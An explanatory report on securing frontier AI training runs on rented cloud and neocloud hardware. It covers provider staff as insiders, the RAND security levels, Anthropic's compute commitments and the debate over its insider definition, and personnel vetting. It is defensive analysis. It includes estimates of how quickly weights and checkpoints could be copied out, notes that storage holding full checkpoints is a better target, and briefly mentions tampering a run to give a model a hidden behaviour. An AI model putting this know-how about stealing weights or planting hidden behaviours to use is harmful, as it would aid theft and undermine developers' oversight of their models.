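# Training frontier AI on rented computers: provider staff, government pressure and the location of hardware

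## What a developer hands over when it rents computers for training

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The company that trains a model is its developer. During training, many thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts its training material well and can carry out useful tasks. Google trains on its own machines, but most other developers use computers that a provider owns or runs for them. The provider may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft) or a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Lambda or Nscale).

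Renting saves a developer years of construction, but it also changes who can reach the model during training. The provider's technicians can enter the building, and its software starts and stops the machines. Governments with power over the provider can give it orders. The hardware is wherever the provider found land and electricity, which may be within an attacker's reach. Judging any of these risks requires some knowledge of what is on the machines and which company controls each part of them.

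### What sits on a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of servers with connections fast enough for all of them to work on one model together. The most valuable thing on it is the set of model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Parts fail often in a cluster of this size, so the developer's software regularly saves the state of the run in a file called a checkpoint and restarts from the latest one after a failure. A checkpoint holds the weights as they stood at that moment, together with the optimiser state, a running record that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. In Adam, a widely used algorithm, the record consists of two averages. If g is the gradient for one weight (how steeply the model's error changes as that weight changes), each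 training step updates

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

where β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1. The weight then moves against the gradient by an amount proportional to m/√v. Without m and v the developer can still resume training, but less smoothly.

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 2 terabytes in ready-to-run form and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A full checkpoint also includes the optimizer's two averages and a more precise copy of each weight. At four bytes each, these add 12 terabytes, for a total of 14. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy the weights alone out of the building in about 27 minutes and the whole checkpoint in a little over three hours. A developer that keeps a hundred checkpoints stores a hundred complete versions of its model, and a thief would need only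 one, preferably from late in training.

The cluster also holds the training code and the training data, which may include material that the developer bought or collected in confidence. The code matters because it contains part of what RAND, an American research organisation, calls algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose techniques are one year behind needs 2.8 times as much computing to reach the same performance, and one two years behind needs 8 times as much. A thief who took the code would not get all of this knowledge, since much of it is in documents,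 conversations and people's heads. Some of it can be worked out from the model's weights, though, so a thief who took only the weights could still learn some of the developer's techniques.

### The layers beneath the developer's software

Everything described so far belongs to the developer, but in a typical rental it runs on a stack of other things that someone else owns.

The building is the lowest layer, and a person inside it can pull out a drive, plug a device into a port or swap a part during a repair. Power and cooling come next, and whoever controls them can stop the run without touching a server. The network carries weights and gradients between chips and checkpoints to storage, so its operator can copy, block or redirect the traffic. If the developer encrypts the traffic, a copy is of little use, but the operator can still block it.

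Firmware is the low-level code inside processors, network cards and other components. It starts before the operating system, and malicious firmware can survive the reinstallation of everything above it. Most servers also contain a small separate management computer that lets technicians restart or reinstall the machine remotely. Above the firmware, a program called a hypervisor often divides the physical server into virtual machines, and on ordinary hardware it can read the memory of each one. The provider runs all of this from its control plane, the software that starts, stops, configures and monitors customers' machines. An administrator with enough rights there may be able to copy a disk or attach it to another machine without going to the data centre.

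A lower layer can generally read or alter what runs on the layers above it unless the hardware prevents this. Encrypting stored checkpoints helps against someone who steals a drive, but much less against someone who controls the running server. The chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so the key is then somewhere in the machine. Confidential computing is meant to address this weakness with hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even while in use.

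### Who controls each layer

Two of the four arrangements that cover most of the market are renting from a hyperscaler and renting from a neocloud. A hyperscaler typically owns or leases the buildings, runs its own control plane and in some cases designs the chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A neocloud often puts its chips in a landlord's building and often offers "bare metal", meaning whole servers without the provider's hypervisor.

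In the third arrangement, the developer leases a data centre, or has one run for it, and fills it with chips that it has bought or leased. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus belonging to TeraWulf, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic also leases chips directly and has other companies operate dedicated sites for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. One of those companies is Fluidstack, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In the fourth arrangement, the developer owns the data centre outright, as Google does for much of its training.

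| Layer | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Leased data centre | Owned data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Provider or its landlord | Landlord or site operator | Developer |
| Power and cooling | Provider | Provider or its landlord | Landlord or site operator | Developer, with the utility outside the fence |
| Network | Provider | Provider | Developer or site operator | Developer |
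| Servers and firmware | Provider | Provider, with code from chip and server makers | Developer or site operator, with makers' code | Developer, with makers' code |
| Virtualisation | Provider | Provider, or developer on bare metal | Developer | Developer |
| Control plane | Provider | Provider | Developer or site operator | Developer |
| Weights, data, training code | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

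These divisions are typical, but a contract can change any of them. Arrangements vary most within the third column. Two developers may both describe a site as leased, even if one has its own engineers there and the other depends on the operator's technicians for every repair. Even a developer that owns its data centre, as in the last column, is not fully independent, because it still relies on chips and firmware made by others.

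Some providers don't fit neatly into any column. SpaceX rents Anthropic time on chips that SpaceX owns. Control is divided much as it would be with a neocloud, but SpaceX is also a rival developer, since its AI division trains its own models.

### Theft, tampering and loss of service

Control over these layers makes three kinds of harm possible. The first is theft, the copying of weights, data or code. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with taking confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case shows that an employee with ordinary working access can take material about the layers beneath a training run. However, Google is both a developer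 and a provider, and Ding stole from his employer rather than from a customer.

Tampering means changing the data, code, weights or hardware so that the run fails or produces a different model from the one the developer intended. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. It disputed press reports of very large losses. The intern, too, worked for the developer, but anyone who can alter files or processes on a rented cluster can spoil a run in the same way, and the symptoms may look like the bugs and hardware faults that occur in every large run. A subtler attacker would give the model a hidden behaviour while leaving the run apparently healthy.

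Loss of service is the most obvious of the three, because the developer notices it at once. It can result from a power cut, an attack, a government order or a commercial decision. Cape Fear Advisors describe an agreement, recorded in SpaceX's prospectus, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029. Either side could end it on ninety days' notice. PitchBook (2026), in research for investors, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, or about two and a half to four months of those fees. That estimate is probably too low now, because the deals have grown. Three years at the original rate would come to $45 billion, but Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that by October a series of deals with SpaceX had reached up to $120.5 billion through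 2029.

The three attacks require quite different access. An attacker can interrupt a run by controlling the power or the account. Stealing the weights requires access to memory, storage or unencrypted traffic, and a way to transfer terabytes of data out. Tampering unnoticed also requires understanding the developer's code.

### RAND's five security levels

A developer has to decide which attackers it wants to protect itself against. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the scale commonly used for this. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably keep from stealing the weights. The figures in the last column are upper limits for a single operation.

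| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take opportunities as they find them | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million |
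| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with varied skills, several years, $1 billion |

The steps between levels are uneven. The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4, and at both levels the attacker can also use state powers that money alone can't buy, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, people whose jobs give them access that outsiders lack. An SL3 claim therefore means much less if it doesn't count the provider's technicians as insiders.

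The levels describe how well a system protects weights from theft. A system at a high level could still lose service if the provider ends the contract. The levels also apply to the whole system, so excellent security in a developer's own offices helps little if an attacker can take the same weights through a weaker control plane at the provider.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, with five parallel levels and a list of 44 ways insights can leak. A developer might aim for level 4 for its weights but level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Level 3 for insights includes formal data classification, insider-threat programmes, network separation and supply-chain checks. Levels 4 and 5 include isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards and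 limits on researchers' travel. The RAND researchers doubt that a company could do all of this without government help.

Public estimates of developers' security in 2026 are limited. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard levels 1 and 2 for insights as largely an extension of established business practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing", and think developers could probably begin level 3 now. That puts the typical developer at about level 2, though these outside researchers did not set out to grade any company. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, similarly places its fictional leading developer at SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3 and still far from protection against states. Neither estimate is an audit, and neither deals separately with the provider's half of the system. For a reader who has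 to rely on a developer's security, SL2 is a reasonable starting assumption, and any claim to a higher level needs evidence.

### How much of their computing developers rent

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a sale of its shares, made the scale of the dependence clearer. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, about eighteen times the $482 million it spent on property and equipment. By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

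Press reports gave very different totals for what Anthropic had promised to pay in future, partly because the company had left its own total blank in the October version. The lowest total, about $475 billion, comes from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, and covers cloud computing bought from the main partners. At least $389.9 billion of it goes to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Adding chip leases raises Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion. Forlini's figure of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of contracts with an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of further capacity for 2028 to 2031. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases yet to start that Global Data Center Hub gives for the end of that year.

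Three figures in the October prospectus also add up to more than $800 billion, but the categories overlap, as Global Data Center Hub points out, so the sum counts some money twice. Purchase commitments at the end of June were $265.6 billion, leases yet to start were $321.4 billion, and agreements made or amended after June were about $245 billion, for a total of about $832 billion.

On 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Substantially all of it relates to compute and infrastructure, according to a company statement quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that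 about $213.8 billion of the total belongs to arrangements that have termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met. That leaves roughly $682 billion without such terms. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments for capacity with no fixed price commitment.

The latest figure for Anthropic's compute commitments, from an amendment of 10 November, is $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion in all before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Four quarters at the level of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would bring in about $68 billion. Of the published totals, $900.9 billion is the one to use for the whole obligation, while Kahn's $475 billion is closer to the amount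 of computing Anthropic had agreed to buy as a cloud service.

Anthropic owes three cloud providers minimum payments whether or not it uses their capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. All three also compete with Anthropic, as the company warns its investors. The Amazon contract allows cancellation only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. If Anthropic merely lost confidence in the people who run Amazon's data centres, it could move its training elsewhere but would still owe Amazon an average of $11 billion a year.

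OpenAI depends on outside providers to a comparable degree, though the figures for its contracts are about a year older and come from announcements and press reports. In autumn 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and its contracts with CoreWeave had reached $22.4 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported another contract with Oracle, worth about $300 billion over roughly five years. OpenAI relies on two other firms at its large site in Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built the data centre and Oracle runs the cloud service inside it. Microsoft and Amazon each supply both developers, so a weakness in either provider's staff or control plane could expose two of the world's leading developers at once.

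## Deciding whether the provider's own people count as attackers

A security plan starts with a list of possible attackers. For a developer that rents its computers, the hardest people to decide on are the provider's own staff, who need access to the machines to keep them running but work for another company. If the developer counts them as attackers, it needs defences inside a building it doesn't control. Leaving them out is cheaper and may be reasonable for some models, but anyone relying on the plan needs to know that the developer has done so.

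The fullest public argument about this took place in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy at Anthropic, replied. Much of the disagreement was about what "insider" means.

### What Anthropic had promised

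Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The version in force at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required its more dangerous models to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. That standard, set out in full in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

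The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees" and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic left out state programmes that target it specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-day flaws (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about).

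A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed the promise further. It defined a basic insider as someone with no standing or temporary access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised strong controls only against basic insiders.

That exclusion dates from 14 May 2025. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still gives the reasoning. For weapons risks, Anthropic worried mainly about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it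 thought a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to lead to that. It therefore concluded that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of stealing the weights made little difference to the risk.

### Habryka's argument

The argument in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) has four premises and a conclusion:

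1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and nothing in the policy exempts the teams of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host its models.
2. Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to those companies.
3. A senior executive at any of them could order staff to give such a team physical access to a machine that holds the weights.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
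5. Anthropic is therefore open to attackers it promised to withstand, and is probably in breach of its policy.

Habryka thought the hyperscalers did not fall under the exemption for about ten highly capable groups, because staff with physical access do not need zero-day flaws, and because a list long enough to include Amazon and Google would be hard to limit to ten. He objected that Anthropic had made a promise it was not keeping, but he did not call its use of these data centres reckless.

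The post was about machines that serve finished models to customers. Its reasoning also applies to training, where the weights are on the provider's machines from the first step. During training the weights are usually at fewer sites, but those sites also hold the checkpoints.

### The replies, and who was authorised to do what

Clinton answered that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception. He declined to discuss particular partners. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic had required its partners to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insider threats. This requirement supports Clinton's account of the rules, but it doesn't show how well the controls would work against the provider's own management.

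Karnofsky instead thought the May 2025 change had put the whole scenario out of scope, since people with authorised access are insiders even if another company employs them. He cited guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which counts contractors, vendors and repair staff as insiders. He also doubted that hyperscalers have teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable.

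Habryka replied that Karnofsky's reading would expand the exception to 2,000 or 3,000 people. He and the people he had asked had taken it to cover 50 to 100. If one person in 10,000 with such access tried to steal the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 1% among 100 people and about 26% among 3,000. The rate is invented, but the chance rises steeply with headcount at any plausible rate.

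Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote concerned access to the systems. A technician may be able to open a server or log in to it without permission to read what it holds. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights. He asked around but still did not know why the policy referred to systems instead.

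This brought most provider staff back into scope. Technicians and managers with no permission to read the weights would not be sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic's promise would cover theft by them. Karnofsky accepted that, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls. Habryka thought such protection was unlikely. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether the defences would work, which outsiders could not check.

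| Person | Excluded if insiders are the developer's staff | Excluded if insiders include anyone with system access | Excluded if insiders are people authorised to read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer with permission to handle weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's office worker with no system access | No | No | No |
| Provider's technician who repairs the servers | No | Yes | No |
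| Provider's executive who can order access | No | Probably | No, unless authorised |
| Provider's technician recruited by a foreign state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row got little attention in the debate. Anthropic excluded both state-compromised insiders and state programmes that target the company, so its promise doesn't cover a technician recruited by a state, whichever definition applies. For a developer worried about foreign intelligence services, that gap probably matters more than the one Habryka identified.

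### How well the premises hold up

The policy's text supports Habryka's reading of what Anthropic promised. Its footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", the changelog refers to the number of "employees", and partners are covered under a separate heading, "third-party environments". RAND's report on securing model weights gives "company employees" as an example of insiders, and one participant in the debate found that nearly all the report's other references to insider threats were also to employees. General usage in the security field, however, supports Karnofsky. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would choose his reading, which seems fair since the policy isn't explicit on this point.

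He inferred where the weights were stored from the cloud regions in which customers could use Claude. This evidence was indirect, because a cloud service can accept a request in one region and process it in another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) supports the broader point, since it lists the main Claude models as running on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

The premise about executives has the least evidence behind it. Habryka imagined staff altering access logs, or diverting a newly assigned machine to a place where the team could work on it. A company that owns the building and the control plane could probably do either. However, several employees would have to keep quiet about a serious crime against a customer, and he cited no case of a cloud provider doing this. He put the chance that at least one of the three hyperscalers had a capable team at 50%, and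 the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. These are one person's guesses, and a year without a known attempt would barely test the second, because it already implies about a 94% chance of that outcome.

On Twitter, Habryka sketched a case in which theft would be profitable. Suppose that 30% of a company's share value depends on having the best model, that stolen weights raise the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of detection is 10%. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3% of the company's value. If detection would destroy a fraction L of the company's value, the expected loss is 0.10 × L, so theft is profitable as long as L is below 30%. With a 50% chance of detection, it is profitable only if L is below 6%. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected that executives would also be risking prison, which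 is not included in a calculation about share prices. Habryka replied that people at Volkswagen had risked prison over diesel emissions for what he thought was a smaller prize.

A provider's employee can also steal without orders from management. Ding and the ByteDance intern both misused ordinary working access at their own companies, and suppliers' staff have done so too. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a software flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They did not reach any weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's second risk report. These cases are a good reason to treat provider staff as possible attackers, even if a plot by a hyperscaler's management is very unlikely.

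The claim that physical access yields the weights is true of ordinary servers, because their chips work on decrypted weights. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference describes protections that, in Habryka's view, most data centres lack. Another participant objected that Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, gives Amazon employees no way to read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design. That is good evidence that a curious administrator could not read the weights, but much weaker evidence that the system would stop engineers who had opened the server and attached their own equipment. It also doesn't apply to a neocloud that lacks such a system. In a training cluster the weights are often split across many servers, so tapping one server may yield only a fragment. The storage system is a better target because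 it holds complete checkpoints.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Habryka's. On the most natural reading, Anthropic promised to protect against its providers' staff, but it has not published enough to show whether it kept that promise.

### What current policies and laws require

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026, and the version in effect from 8 July does not define "insider". In that version, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and leaves the details to its risk reports. In the February report, Anthropic still counted corporate espionage as in scope but not sophisticated insiders, and repeated the disputed definition almost word for word. The August report had the same scope, by ai.rud.is's account. Anthropic acknowledged in that report that no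 frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. It also expected the problem to grow as it took on computing from providers whose security varied in maturity.

Both reports list ten security controls, and most of them have little effect on a provider's technician. In the February report, Anthropic says that a second employee must approve access to the weights, only approved software runs on employees' devices, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems holding weights. Those rules stop people who come in through Anthropic's own login system, but a technician standing at an open server doesn't need to log in. Limits on outgoing data would slow a theft over the network if Anthropic, not the provider, controls them, but they wouldn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

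Anthropic sets a higher standard in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once models can replace a developer's research staff or greatly speed up AI progress, it thinks that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The insiders it names are employees and contractors, up to the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard on its own. It also says that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, Anthropic could stop counting Google or Microsoft as a company among its potential attackers, though it would presumably still count a technician acting alone.

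The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for highly capable models to be protected by controls such as layered defences, restricted access, supply-chain security and independent audits. It does not specify which attackers it covers and which it excludes, so it is unclear whether OpenAI intends to defend against a technician at Oracle or Crusoe.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, from roughly SL2 for models that give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks to roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3 up, so the SL2 recommendation gives no assurance about them. Google runs most of its own data centres, and the technicians there are largely its own employees and contractors, so it seldom has to distinguish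 its own insiders from a provider's.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, comes closer to a definition by access. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insider threats. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model parameters or the systems that manage that access. A technician who can open the servers might well obtain such access. The term "contractors" less clearly covers people who work for a contractor's landlord or repair firm.

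California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". Provider staff must be one or the other, so a developer cannot leave them out. However, the law requires only a description of the security and sets no minimum strength. It constrains developers here mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks, which makes a vague promise about insiders legally risky. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its scaling policy alone does not show everything it has committed to.

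### Writing a scope that leaves no doubt

Habryka suggested three changes to Anthropic's wording, in order of preference: an explicit exemption for major compute providers, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a definition of "insider". A developer writing a new plan can avoid the word. It can group people by what they can reach, regardless of employer or permission, and then state how much backing an attacker in each group would need to defeat the plan.

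A hypothetical developer rents one training cluster and finds that 300 people have some form of access to it. The developer employs 50 of them, and the provider, its landlord and their contractors employ the other 250. In the table below, "stop" means the plan must prevent theft of the weights, "detect" means it must reveal a theft within a day, and "accept" means the developer knowingly carries the risk.

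| What the person can do | People | Acting alone | With one accomplice | On the employer's orders | For a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights with permission | 40 | Stop | Detect | Detect | Accept |
| Touch or open the machines | 180 | Stop | Stop | Detect | Accept |
| Change the software or network beneath the developer's | 60 | Stop | Detect | Detect | Accept |
| Order any of these people to act | 20 | Stop | Detect | Detect | Accept |

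If this developer had written only that "sophisticated insiders are out of scope", some readers would have thought it meant the developer's own 50 people, and others all 300. The table also limits what the developer can claim on RAND's scale. A claim to SL3 requires "stop" in every row of the "acting alone" column. A plan that accepts theft on behalf of a foreign state cannot meet SL4.

A person who fits several rows of the table belongs in the one with the strictest requirement. Anyone who fits no row counts as an outside attacker, so that overlooking someone makes the plan stricter. To keep the table up to date, the developer recounts the people in it whenever the provider changes a landlord, a repair firm or another subcontractor.

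Headcounts will be hardest to get for people employed furthest from the developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how about 50,000 people at human-feedback vendors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the usual biological-weapons filters. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. This case did not involve cloud staff or access to weights, but a landlord's guards and a chip maker's repair crew are just as far from the developer's own checks. The developer should get those headcounts from the provider before signing, while it can still choose another provider.

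## Limiting who at the provider can reach the machines

A developer can reduce the number of people at the provider who can reach its machines, and limit what the rest can do, through personnel security. The usual procedure has five steps: list the roles with access, cut the list, vet the people still on it, supervise their work, and end their access when they leave. Most of these people work for the provider, so the provider has to carry out most of the steps. The developer writes them into the contract and checks that they happen.

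The provider shortens the list of people with access before vetting those who remain, because each of them adds work to the later steps. It could interview the referees of a few dozen employees every year, but hardly those of thousands.

### Cutting the list

Access can be physical or administrative. Technicians who replace failed parts handle the servers, drives and cables directly. Control-plane engineers have administrative access and may never visit the building. Support staff read logs and diagnostic files, and sometimes join a remote session to trace a fault. Contractors service the chips, the power supply and the cooling. Guards and cleaners can open doors, though they usually lack the tools or training to do much to the machines. Managers can give any of these people access, so a list of who can reach the machines should include managers too.

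Providers prefer to share staff across customers because it is efficient, so many people can reach machines they will never work on. At a hypothetical provider, 2,500 people might have some way to reach a developer's cluster. The table shows how the provider could limit unsupervised access to 75 people.

| Role | Before | After | What the provider changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 400 | 30 | A fixed crew replaces the shared rota |
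| Control-plane engineers | 700 | 12 | Permissions cover this cluster only and expire after each job |
| Support staff | 900 | 8 | A named team handles this developer's faults |
| Contractors | 300 | 10 | All but a resident repair team come in under escort |
| Guards and cleaners | 120 | 10 | Most badges open only the outer doors |
| Managers who can grant access | 80 | 5 | Only five managers can approve a new name |
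| Total | 2,500 | 75 | |

Keep the assumed rate of one would-be thief per 10,000 people a year, and suppose that each person decides independently of the others. If p is that rate and n is the number of people, the chance of at least one bad actor in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 2,500 people the chance is about 22%, and with 75 it is about 0.75%. Over a three-year contract the figures rise to 53% and 2.2%.

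There is little public evidence for estimating the rate. If it were one in 1,000, the yearly chances would be 92% and 7%. Cutting the list would still help a great deal, but giving 75 people access would no longer look safe.

The other assumption, that people turn bad independently, does not hold when a foreign intelligence service picks someone who already has access and offers them money or threatens them. A short list may even make that choice easier. If such targeting raised the yearly rate among the 75 people to 33 in 10,000, the chance of a bad actor would be back at 22%. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the risk from opportunists than to the risk from states. Against states, the main benefit of a short list is that the provider can watch each person on it more closely.

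Access lists also tend to get longer again after they are cut. An engineer gets emergency access during an outage and keeps it, or a manager adds a second crew for a busy month. Making permissions expire automatically helps. Engineers who can approve their own access requests should count as already having access.

### Vetting the people who remain

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed public plan for vetting. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that worked with security staff from AI developers and data-centre companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029.

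The draft assigns every position to one of five Sensitivity Levels, based on how close the position is to the most sensitive models and the systems that protect them. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. Each level adds the obligations in the last column to those of the levels below it.

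| Tier | Screening and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper vetting, with the same kind of periodic checks and audits | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper vetting and closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
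| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and with referees | Notice of travel, acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring, rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Staff are also screened again when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up a warning sign. The intervals between screenings are short by government standards. For decades, people with US clearances typically went five to ten years between in-depth reviews, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*.

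Even so, screening about once a year leaves a lot of time for theft. Someone who turns malicious at a random moment will wait an average of nine months for rescreening at SenL-1 and six and a half months at SenL-5. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, spent about a year uploading documents. Rescreening at these intervals might have caught him only after he had uploaded most of them, if at all.

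Thiergart and colleagues describe the scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, and they acknowledge that it may not be enough against the attackers SL5 is supposed to stop. A company can check court records and call references, but it has no right to ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant has been meeting a foreign handler. It can't buy clearances for its staff either, because an applicant needs a government agency as sponsor and an official reason to see classified information, according to a RAND report on federal vetting.

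Employment law also makes vetting harder. California requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on someone to tell them about it, get their written permission and offer them a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons, of the counter-espionage organisation 2430 Group, that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies may help AI companies, but it is less clear whether that help would extend to a neocloud's technicians or its landlord's guards.

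Government help with screening staff could also be slow. In June 2018 the federal system had more than 725,000 background investigations pending. Screening is harder still at data centres abroad, and the SL5 draft leaves open what would count as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices.

A developer buying capacity today can reasonably expect private vetting to remove people with obvious warning signs, such as undisclosed business ties or serious debts. But it cannot rely on vetting to find an agent prepared by a competent intelligence service.

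### Escorting everyone else

People who haven't passed the vetting will still need to enter the protected areas, for example to repair a pump. Under the SL5 draft, a SenL-5 holder must escort anyone without SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, for the whole visit and log what they do. How well this works depends largely on how much the escort understands about the work.

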